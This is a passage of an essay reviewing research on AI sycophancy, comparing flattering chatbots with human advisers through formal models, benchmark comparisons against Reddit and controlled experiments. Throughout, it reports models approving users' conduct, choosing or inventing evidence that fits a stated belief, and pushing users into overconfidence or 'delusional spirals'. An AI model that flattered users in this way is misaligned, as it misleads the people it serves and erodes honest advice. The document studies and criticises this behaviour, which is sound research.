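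Batista and Griffiths prove that the examples do not change the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users. Individual users nevertheless grow more confident, without learning which hypothesis is true. If everyone in a large group starts out 60% sure of one hypothesis and 40% sure of its rival, and each user keeps naming a hypothesis in proportion to her current belief, about 60% of them will eventually be certain of the first and 40% certain of the second, whichever is true.

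To test this they adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online, who stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They made three guesses in all. The five groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions:

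| Chatbot's instructions | Example for someone who guesses "increases by 2" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give even numbers from a fixed random list | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradict the guess while obeying the rule | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Make the person feel clever | Left to the chatbot | 11.8% |
| Confirm the guess while obeying the rule | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no instruction on choosing sequences | Left to the chatbot | 5.9% |

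Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average when the chatbot confirmed people's guesses, and by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot contradicted people and by 56.8 points when they saw random sequences. The ordinary chatbot therefore affected confidence much like the one instructed to confirm every guess.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance, and the ordinary chatbot did only marginally worse than the contradicting one. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is far too large to be due to chance, but few human advisers would offer random examples either. The ordinary chatbot may also not have been flattering users, since Batista and Griffiths suggest that it could have interpreted a guess as a request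 for examples that fit.

They also say that language models introduce a "qualitatively different dynamic", because a search engine selects existing material and a model generates material on demand. Their mathematics doesn't depend on this difference. It requires only that the examples depend on the user's hypothesis, as they would with a research assistant told to find supporting cases. In the experiment, too, every sequence from the confirming chatbot was a genuine example of the rule, and a person could have picked the same sequences from a list.

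People can do this to themselves. In Wason's original task, the sequences they chose to test overwhelmingly fitted their guess. The chatbot experiment had no group that chose its own sequences and no group that got them from a human partner, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot made matters worse.

### A hundred rounds of agreement

A user's opinion can also shape a chatbot's answer, which then strengthens the opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a user who starts out thinking a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, is 50% likely to be true. In each round, she says the claim is true or false, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at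 random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the view she stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

The simulated chatbots mix the two strategies in different proportions. After each reply, a user who believes her chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of whichever side the reply supports by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she becomes over 99% confident in a falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the truth by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

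They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each mixture. Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people than a sycophantic one, so the feedback between user and chatbot does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

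Two remedies reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true statements, it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to mention. They then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates of sycophancy, spirals declined because heavy flattery is easy to detect. With these informed users, a chatbot that told only selected truths was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

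The "ideal Bayesians" in the title include two kinds of user. The naive user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user accounts for possible sycophancy, and probability theory limits how often she can be misled. If she starts at 50% and is right about how likely each level of sycophancy is, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged across those levels. The large effects therefore come from people who don't know what kind of source they are using. Small effects can still matter when many people use the same product, and Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

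They don't present the mechanism as peculiar to AI. They mention King Lear's flatterers, the subordinates of powerful people, and "co-rumination", in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts. Few friends will discuss one question for the full hundred rounds, though friends who ruminate together might.

The model also assumes that the replies change the user's mind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a rival account of real cases, in which the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Radio and television have likewise supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

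### Free advice that discourages checking

Advice can make decisions worse without any flattery. In the model from *Does AI Help or Harm?*, a perfect warning of severe cases lowers the value of treatment decisions by about 17.6%. Severe cases make up 10% of patients, and treating them is worth 3 units each. Another 30% are mild cases, for whom treatment is worth 1. Treatment harms the remaining 60%, for whom it is worth −3. Leaving any patient untreated is worth 0.

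Without the AI signal, the doctor puts about 0.24 units of effort per patient into tests and makes decisions worth about 0.36, for a net value of 0.12. With the signal, she treats every severe case and gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. Treatment would harm two out of three of the other patients, and finding the ones it would help is no longer worth the effort of testing, so she stops testing and treats none of them. Her net value rises to 0.30, but the patients with mild cases she would have found go untreated. Whether the advice did harm overall depends on whether the people who save the effort also bear the consequences of the decisions.

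In a second example, the task is to sort cases into three urgent categories and one routine one. The advice draws attention towards the routine category, and the decisions lose about 0.6% of their value. Making the advice more informative doesn't reliably fix this, because whenever a harmful signal of this sort exists, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and only later improves them.

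A specialist could supply the same signal. The signal is free in the model, which fits AI better because specialists usually charge, but doctors also get free informal opinions from colleagues.

### Same equations, different numbers

Someone who thinks AI is worse than older sources can accept all these models and argue that the numbers in them are different for AI, which would make the harm distinctive in degree. The worked example shows how much those numbers could matter.

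If a source flatters one time in ten, its agreement justifies 81% confidence in a belief, but if it flatters nine times in ten, its agreement justifies only 62%. A trusting user becomes 86% confident in both cases, so her error grows as flattery becomes more frequent. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models give sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time, but they cite no comparable figure for people.

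Users can undo much of the effect of flattery by discounting the advice they get. Conlon and Schwardmann add a small model to their experiment in which users subtract the flattery they expect, so that only unexpected flattery distorts their choices. Suppose two users start 10 points apart and both give the advice a weight of 0.4. If the assistant flatters them as much as they expect, the gap between them narrows by 4 points. If it shades its answer 2 points further toward each user's view than that user expects, the gap narrows by 2.4 points. The gap widens only if the unexpected shading exceeds 5 points for each user, half the original distance. In their experiment, frequent AI users converged more than others, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount.

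Most people have had a lifetime to learn how much to discount their mother's praise, but only a few years to learn this for AI assistants. A developer can also change an assistant's manner overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, so users who discounted its praise correctly last month may now discount it too much or too little. Friends seldom change so abruptly, although a newspaper can when it gets a new editor.

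Repeated consultations matter only if people misjudge how independent the answers are. If three honest sources with separate information agree, that would justify raising a belief from 60% to 99%. If one flattering assistant gives an answer and then repeats it twice, the justified figure stays at 69%, but a user who counts the replies as three honest, independent opinions will reach 99%. Three friends who have heard the same one-sided story aren't independent either, but consulting them takes more effort than asking an assistant again, and they may disagree.

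The remaining number is the chance that someone else will correct the user. Suppose an honest friend who is right 80% of the time contradicts her. Her confidence falls from 86% to 60% if she had trusted one flattering answer, but only from 99% to 96% if she had counted three. Frequent use and lack of correction can therefore do more damage together than either alone would suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues report that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If so, its users may also be slower to ask the friend.

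## AI advisers and human advisers compared directly

The formal models of flattery require an estimate of how much more often AI assistants flatter people than humans do. Cheng and colleagues tried to measure this in the first of their studies published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. For many of these prompts, they also had human replies or verdicts.

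### Eleven models and Reddit's answers

The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and seven models that anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so none of these models is current. GPT-4o classified each reply as explicitly approving of what the user had done or planned, explicitly disapproving, implicitly approving, or neutral. The main measure is the share of explicit approvals among the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

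| Prompts | Number | Human approval | Average AI approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Quarrels in which a Reddit forum blamed the person asking | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing possibly harmful acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. A table in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues puts the models between 77% and 94% on general advice, with an average of about 87%, some 48 points above the human figure of 39%. The paper's abstract says the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. A 49% relative increase would bring the human figure to only 58%. (The *Science* text gives 48 for general advice and 49 in the abstract.) A chart caption in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people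 less likely to apologize* also gives the gaps in points, from 38 for the least approving model to 55 for the most.

However, the measure leaves out most of the replies, including 68% of the human ones. When these are included, using counts in the preprint, 12% of human answers to general requests explicitly approved and 19% explicitly disapproved, compared with 25% and 3% for the average model. The models therefore approved about twice as often as Reddit's advisers but disapproved only a sixth as often, and the difference in disapproval accounts for more of the gap. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, explicitly approved about as rarely as people did.

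Cheng and colleagues had good reason to drop the other replies, because their two annotators agreed 84% of the time when they only had to separate approval from disapproval, but just 49% of the time when they also had to tell implied approval from neutrality. When the researchers counted implied approval as well, every model still approved more often than people did.

The second set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a person had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top commenter replied that without bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Across 2,000 such posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

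The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned, so it doesn't measure how lenient people are. Suppose, for illustration, that voters had split 60 to 40 against every poster. A voter picked at random would then side with the poster 40% of the time, and a model that did so 51% of the time would be only 11 points more lenient. The result shows that the models often excuse conduct that a crowd has condemned, but not how often a single human adviser would do the same.

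The researchers collected no human replies for the third set, so the 47% can't support any claim about how AI differs from people. A single average for "AI" also hides large differences between models and tasks. Qwen approved of 22% of the possibly harmful acts and DeepSeek of 71%, yet Qwen was the most lenient model on the Reddit quarrels, where it took the poster's side 79% of the time. The models had to give a bare verdict on those quarrels, and when they could answer freely, the average rose from 51% to 56%.

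### Whether Reddit can stand in for a friend

Of the 3,027 human answers behind the 39% figure, 2,988 came from Reddit, and professional advice columnists wrote the other 39. If Reddit is as argumentative as Maier and colleagues think, the comparison may show only that chatbots are gentler than an unusually combative group of people.

Maier and colleagues cite *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which examines the features of replies that people reward in seven collections of ratings. It identifies recurring differences between pairs of replies and estimates how much each one changes a reply's chance of being preferred, allowing for length. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while the raters in another collection marked such replies down. This partly supports the objection, but Reddit users also preferred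 encouragement and personal stories to practical guidance, and this difference raised a reply's chance of being preferred by about 10 points. The paper studies data for training AI and doesn't discuss the comparison between Reddit and chatbots.

Their results concern what Reddit users reward, which matters here because Cheng and colleagues mostly used the answers with the most votes. The voters are bystanders who lose nothing if the person who asked goes away hurt, and some may enjoy a good put-down. A friend's advice, by contrast, has to be acceptable to the person who asked for it. Bluntness may therefore have helped human answers get enough votes to be used in the study.

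Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that their findings held up against other baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers. Reddit's unusual moral norms are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the models' verdicts differ from the forum's. But the researchers mention this check in connection with the forum quarrels, and the 39% figure for general advice still depends almost entirely on Reddit. A paid worker's private judgment also doesn't show what the worker would say to the person concerned, since someone may think a friend behaved badly and still tell him that he did nothing wrong.

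The property-price experiments by Luo and colleagues show how people's advice changes when they know what the other person wants to hear. Advisers looked at 66 properties, each with a stated price 20% too high or too low. They advised a partner on whether the true price was higher or lower than stated and how much to bet, both before and after seeing his opinion. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers made him disagree with the adviser's original judgment in half of the cases where they showed his opinion.

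Advisers were much more likely to reverse their advice when their partner disagreed. They did this more often when the partner was right, which is sensible, but they also did it when the partner was wrong, even if they had been more confident than the partner.

A further round suggests that advisers were being agreeable rather than learning from the partner. They gave advice on the same properties again, this time without seeing any opinions, and were told it would go either to the same partner or to someone new. Those advising someone new dropped more of the first partner's views. If they had come to believe those views, the change of partner should have made no difference.

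In one stage of a third experiment, the partner accepted 70% of the advice that agreed with him and 30% of the advice that didn't. In another stage, he did the reverse. Advisers agreed with him somewhat less when he rewarded disagreement, though only 67 of the 111 changed in that direction. A reinforcement learning model fitted their choices best. In this model, advisers learned more from having agreeable advice accepted than from having it rejected, so they kept expecting him to accept agreeable advice. Training on approval can make an AI assistant agreeable in a similar way, but these advisers favoured agreement before they had any feedback.

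The experiments by Luo and colleagues had no AI adviser, and the 346 participants were mostly young adults in China advising a stranger about houses. The results don't show whether people or assistants flatter more, but they suggest that the answers bystanders vote for on Reddit are poor evidence of what people say directly to someone whose opinion they know.

### A live chat with ChatGPT or a stranger

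Maier and colleagues avoided the Reddit problem by having people and a chatbot give live advice on the same decision. Their November 2026 study of the £97 lottery prize had 572 participants, about 150 of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, knowing that the researchers would carry out their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. The human and AI advisers had nearly the same instructions, and the researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

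| Average result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | |
| Chats in which the adviser challenged them | 0% | 3% | |
| Trustworthiness, rated out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Sycophancy, rated out of 7 | 5.68 | 4.81 | |
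| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | |

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as more trustworthy, more rational and more convincing than the human advisers. The differences in affirmation and ratings were far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in donations could have been due to chance, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people had planned to give before the chat.

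Agreement seems to have made human advisers more likeable too. People who found their adviser more sycophantic tended to find the adviser less manipulative, and the correlation was almost identical for the chatbot (−0.41) and for humans (−0.40). They also tended to trust the adviser more in both groups, with a slightly stronger correlation for human advisers. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that flattery works the same way whether it comes from a chatbot or a person.

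The gap between 87% and 47% looks much like the one between the models and Reddit, but it arises differently. Reddit's advisers often criticised the person who asked. The human advisers in the live chats almost never did, and in about half the chats they neither affirmed nor challenged the person. Put together, the two studies suggest that people are blunt with strangers on a public forum and polite, or merely brief, in a private chat. (A decision about how much to give to charity also offers less to criticise than a family quarrel does.)

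Length probably explains part of the gap. The chatbot wrote eight times as much as the human advisers, so it had many more opportunities to say something approving. The 87% and 47% also include implied approval, which the annotators in the earlier study had trouble distinguishing from neutrality. An annotator could easily label one human adviser's "sounds good" as approval and another's "up to you" as neutral. The chatbot was probably more affirming than the people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

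The donations are limited evidence that the extra flattery was harmless, partly because the study was small. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £8 or raised them by as much as £3 compared with human advice. In the researchers' own analysis, the data favour no difference between the two kinds of advice by about five to one, but a drop of £8 from £28 would matter a good deal to a charity.

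Another reason is that a flatterer approves of what people already plan to do. Someone who plans to give £25 and is told that this is a fine amount will give £25, as they would have with no adviser, so average donations are a poor test for flattery. Confidence is a better test, because people should become surer of a plan when an adviser approves of it. People with either kind of adviser were four or five points more confident than those with none, but the differences could be due to chance, and people who used the chatbot were no more confident than those who talked to a person. This is better evidence than the donations that the chatbot's flattery did little extra harm here.

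The advisers' suggestions may also explain why the donations were so similar. When they named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.7 on average and the human advisers £35.9, though the chatbot named one in 64% of chats and the human advisers in 33%. When the researchers had the same model make the decision without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues think the model's suggestions resembled those of human advisers because it was accommodating the people it was talking to. If so, its agreeableness made its advice more like a person's, and anyone who tested it only in isolation would have expected it to urge people to give everything away.

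The human advisers were strangers recruited online. They had no friendship to protect, no special knowledge of charities and little reason to write more than a few lines. A friend might have flattered more, and a financial adviser might have flattered less and explained more. ChatGPT's high ratings show that people preferred it to terse strangers, who are easy to outdo.

Only 64% of the participants who talked to a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, and only 60% of the human advisers believed that they were talking to a person. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT knew what it was. Some of the ratings of human advice therefore came from people who thought they were rating an inferior chatbot. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses without the participants who doubted that their human adviser was human, and the main results stayed the same. Three smaller differences disappeared,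 including one in how far people said the advice had changed their minds.

Finally, each participant made a single decision after a chat of four or five minutes, so the experiment couldn't have detected the effects of repeated use.

### Dishonesty and selfishness

Earlier experiments compared written advice rather than live conversation. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2024) tested whether AI-generated and human-written advice could make people more or less honest. As Maier and colleagues summarise the result, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest regardless of whether it came from a human or an AI. Today's assistants write far better than the systems of that time, but the main finding doesn't depend on the quality of the writing, because even the older AI advice had this effect.

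A later study by some of the same researchers, also summarised by Maier and colleagues, looked at people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. The source of the advice, AI or human, affected how responsible others held them but not how much others would pay to punish them. People may therefore see following an AI's advice as a different sort of excuse from following a human's, without treating the person who followed it any differently.

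*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) did find a difference in behaviour. The study used three classic games, according to an appendix to an earlier version (2024). In a stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common fund. In a dictator game, one player divides some money with another who has no say. People who received human advice cooperated more in the stag hunt and gave more in the other two games. They also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

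Babin and Chauhan's result seems to conflict with the study by Maier and colleagues, in which people preferred the chatbot and gave about the same amount after either kind of advice. The dictator game is quite similar to the decision about the lottery prize, but the studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. Babin and Chauhan's participants received written advice and couldn't discuss it, and the earlier version of their paper dates from May 2024, two and a half years before the chats with ChatGPT-5.5. Donations in the newer study were also slightly higher after human advice than after AI advice, so the difference was at least in the same direction in both studies.

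The advice also differed in content. Babin and Chauhan report that the humans wrote more specifically and appealed more to social norms, while the AI guided people through the reasoning and focused on risk and strategy. People may well give more after reading that sharing is the decent thing to do than after reading an analysis of the possible payoffs. The content and source of the advice changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the content was responsible, an economist who gave the same strategic advice might make people just as selfish, and a developer could probably undo the effect by instructing the AI to discuss norms.

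### The same words with different labels

In Study 2b, a source-label experiment on 801 people, Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the source from that of the text. Each person imagined having written one of four Reddit posts whose author the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In one post, a man at his brother's Christmas gathering tells his parents and siblings that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday.

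The participants then read one of two replies. The flattering one told the man that he was not in the wrong, that it was natural to want to share joyful news, and that he had handled the matter as carefully as he could. The critical one told him that he was in the wrong and should have waited for a better time. AI wrote both replies, but the researchers told half the participants that the reply came from another person and the other half that it came from an AI.

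Readers of the flattering reply rated themselves about 1.5 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than readers of the critical one, and were about a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Labelling the reply as written by an AI or by a human made no significant difference to either result, whether the reply was flattering or critical. People thought better of a reply when they believed a human had written it, and trusted the supposed human's moral character about a point more, but trusting the AI less did not protect them from its flattery. Cheng and colleagues note that labels have also failed to weaken the effect of persuasive messages written by AI.

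This is evidence against the claim that AI flattery does a distinctive kind of harm. The harm showed no sign of shrinking when the text was attributed to a person, as it should have if people were misled because they knew they were dealing with a machine, perhaps assuming that it had no reason to take sides. The text itself doesn't seem distinctive either. A kind relative could easily write a few sentences assuring a man that he need not feel guilty, and they would presumably have the same effect.

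A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the "AI" and "human" labels had equal effects. Given the uncertainty Cheng and colleagues report, it seems the label could have changed the effect on people's sense of being right by almost half a point, nearly a third of the total, without showing up clearly. Two real influences may also have cancelled each other out. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser more objective. If readers found the AI more objective but the human more trustworthy, the two labels could have similar effects for different reasons.

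The supposed human in this experiment was also a stranger. A reply labelled as a friend's might have had less effect, since people expect friends to take their side, or more, since they value a friend's opinion. Participants also imagined someone else's quarrel and read only one reply. The experiment can't test features that emerge over many conversations, or the combined effect of privacy, availability and apparent neutrality.

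Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also varied the apparent source. They found that people followed moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether it appeared to come from a chatbot or a moral adviser. They suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a moral dilemma. They think chatbots worsen this existing problem by making advice so easy to get.

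That is a claim about degree, which Study 2b can't test. The researchers gave everyone either the flattering or the critical reply, which removed any difference in how often humans and assistants write such replies and how often people ask each for advice. If a flattering reply does the same damage under either label, the total damage depends on how many of these replies people receive.

Rough arithmetic suggests that how often someone consults an adviser matters more than how readily the adviser affirms him. Suppose again that the man in the quarrel over the loan talks to a chatbot thirty times a month and to a friend twice, and that they affirm him at the rates found in the live chats, 87% for the chatbot and 47% for the friend. He would then hear about 26 affirming replies from the chatbot and one from the friend. The chatbot's higher rate accounts for slightly less than a twofold difference,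 while the number of times he asks accounts for a fifteenfold one. The friend may well be more flattering than a stranger recruited online, but even a friend who affirmed him every time would do so only twice a month.

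## Flattering AI compared with neutral AI or no advice

The number of affirming replies someone receives matters only if each reply does some harm, and that depends on what the person would have read instead. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared people given a flattering AI with people given a critical AI, a neutral AI or no advice. None included a group with human advisers, so they can show whether flattering AI harms or benefits people, but not whether its effects differ from those of human advisers.

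### Flattery against disapproval

In Study 2a, Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels from their source-label experiment, such as the one over the pregnancy announcement. They then read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Study 3 had 800 people recall a quarrel of their own and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model took people's side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved.

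People who got approval felt 62% more in the right in Study 2a and 25% more in Study 3. They were also 28% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The published differences imply roughly these averages on seven-point scales:

| | Disapproving AI | Flattering AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right, imagined quarrel | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| In the right, own quarrel | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Willing to make amends, imagined quarrel | 5.2 | 3.7 |
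| Willing to make amends, own quarrel | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Flattery also changed what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who got approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got disapproval. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. In Study 2a, whether the replies sounded warm and human or like a machine made no significant difference to how people judged themselves.

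Participants trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more than the disapproving one and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", even when it had only repeated their own view.

These results compare flattering AI with an AI that told people they were wrong, so they measure the difference between approval and disapproval, not the effect of flattery on someone who would otherwise have asked nobody. If people in Study 3 would have rated themselves 5.2 with no advice, flattery had no effect, and disapproval did them some good by making them less sure of themselves. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, flattery caused the whole difference. The first possibility is plausible because people tend to remember their own quarrels in a way that favours them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often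 took neutral replies for quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 participants, four topics and four language models. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. People considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

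Rathje and colleagues attributed the changes in attitude to a one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If that is right, flattering AI changes political opinions by a method partisan newspapers have always used, and the validation people enjoy is more like what friends offer. Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss the same experiments, report that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, and that models instructed to flatter or disagree changed them only sometimes.

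A Korean article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It Is People Who Choose AI That Agrees"), describes a similar experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

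Longer replies may not indicate deeper thought, because someone facing an objection has more to explain. Feeling that one has learned something is also weak evidence of learning. Hall and Hart ask whether AI makes people's thinking lax or whether people's preference for validation makes AI flattering. They lean towards the second explanation, and people bring the same preference to their friends and newspapers.

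### Ordinary AI advice against none

Most people deciding whether to consult a chatbot are choosing between asking and not asking, rather than between a flattering chatbot and a stern one. Conlon and Schwardmann studied that choice in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, 24 of which involved real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send some to a stranger, who would get double the amount sent but had a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. Participants first said which way they were leaning, in this case towards sending little or a substantial amount. Then they either decided without a chat or first talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

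The ordinary chatbot flattered people mostly through its choice of arguments. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised were supportive. Even so, it drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary from person to person). The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the arguments were supportive and the narrowing almost disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than with no advice.

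Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a flattering AI would drive people apart. Most of those who predicted the opposite seemed to expect flattery to backfire, perhaps because people would see through it and think again. Only 2.4% predicted both that people would move closer together and that flattery would work against this. The survey had drawn the researchers' attention to flattery before asking for predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

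The 0.22 figure probably overstates the narrowing. Three of the decisions had only two options, and most people presumably chose the one they were leaning towards. If a chat confuses some of them into switching, the two groups move closer together even though nobody has learned anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about their choices in these three tasks instead of the choices themselves, the overall narrowing fell to about 0.13. But confusion can't explain everything, because people's accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks that had a correct answer.

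Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract information from the advice and discount the flattery they expect, as in their formal model. The narrowing was greater when the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. It wasn't related to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. There was also no sign that opposing arguments influenced users more than supporting ones. Since most of the arguments supported the way users were leaning, taking them all at face value should therefore have moved users further in that direction. They moved back instead, which suggests they made some allowance for the slant.

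People in the other experiments didn't seem to notice any slant, which is the main difficulty for this account. They called flattering models objective and unbiased, and someone who thinks an adviser is unbiased has no reason to discount the advice. Perhaps people discount praise out of habit without calling it bias, or recognise a slant more easily in advice about a savings account than in advice about their own conduct. The evidence for the account is correlations within the experiment, which can't establish whether it is right.

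To check whether their ordinary chatbot was unusually mild, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 opening messages (one for each of two leanings on every decision) to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more flattering one. The slant has not trended upward since 2024.

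This is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot was typical, at least for short exchanges about economic decisions. The check covered only each model's first reply, so it doesn't show whether a model becomes more flattering over a long conversation. It also doesn't show how a model responds to someone who wants approval for a personal decision, such as skipping his brother's birthday.

### Why the results differ

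The experiments differ in what they compared with flattering AI, what they measured and what people talked about. The table includes another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict.

| Experiment | Comparison | Subject | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI | Quarrels | Feelings and intentions | Flattered people felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
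| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable AI | Politics | Stated attitudes | Flattered people were more extreme and more certain |
| Hall and Hart | Challenging AI | Relationship problems | Enjoyment and engagement | Flattered people enjoyed it more but felt they learned less |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI | Conflicts | Blame and perspective-taking | No sign of added blame or less perspective-taking |
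| Conlon and Schwardmann | No advice | Mostly economic decisions | Mostly paid choices | Ordinary AI drew people together, and extra flattery largely cancelled this |

Different comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. Flattering AI looks most harmful when compared with an AI that argues with people, and much less harmful when compared with neutral AI or no advice. The study of 1,099 people is especially useful because two of its researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also ran the experiments on quarrels. With a neutral comparison, they and their colleagues found no increase in how much people blamed the other person. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but it suggests that the arguing AI's disapproval accounted for part of the earlier gap.

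The findings on self-regard follow the same pattern. In the political experiments, people thought more highly of themselves after talking to flattering chatbots than after talking to disagreeable ones. But when Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering AI with neutral AI, they found that even three weeks with the flattering one didn't significantly raise how people rated themselves against the average person.

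A large difference between the effects of flattering and critical AI still matters. Suppose the man in the quarrel over the loan would call his brother after talking to a critical assistant, but not after talking to a flattering one. By choosing to offer the flattering one, the developer has deprived him of good advice. But consulting the AI harmed him only if it left him worse off than if he had never asked.

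The outcomes also differ. In both studies by Cheng and colleagues, flattery changed people's sense of being right more than their willingness to make amends, and neither study recorded whether anyone later apologised. If flattery affects actions even less than willingness to act, an experiment on paid choices should find less harm.

Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's results are hard to classify as a benefit or a harm. Their participants became more confident in decisions that had no correct answer, which could happen because a good adviser helped them work out what they wanted or because a flatterer told them they already knew.

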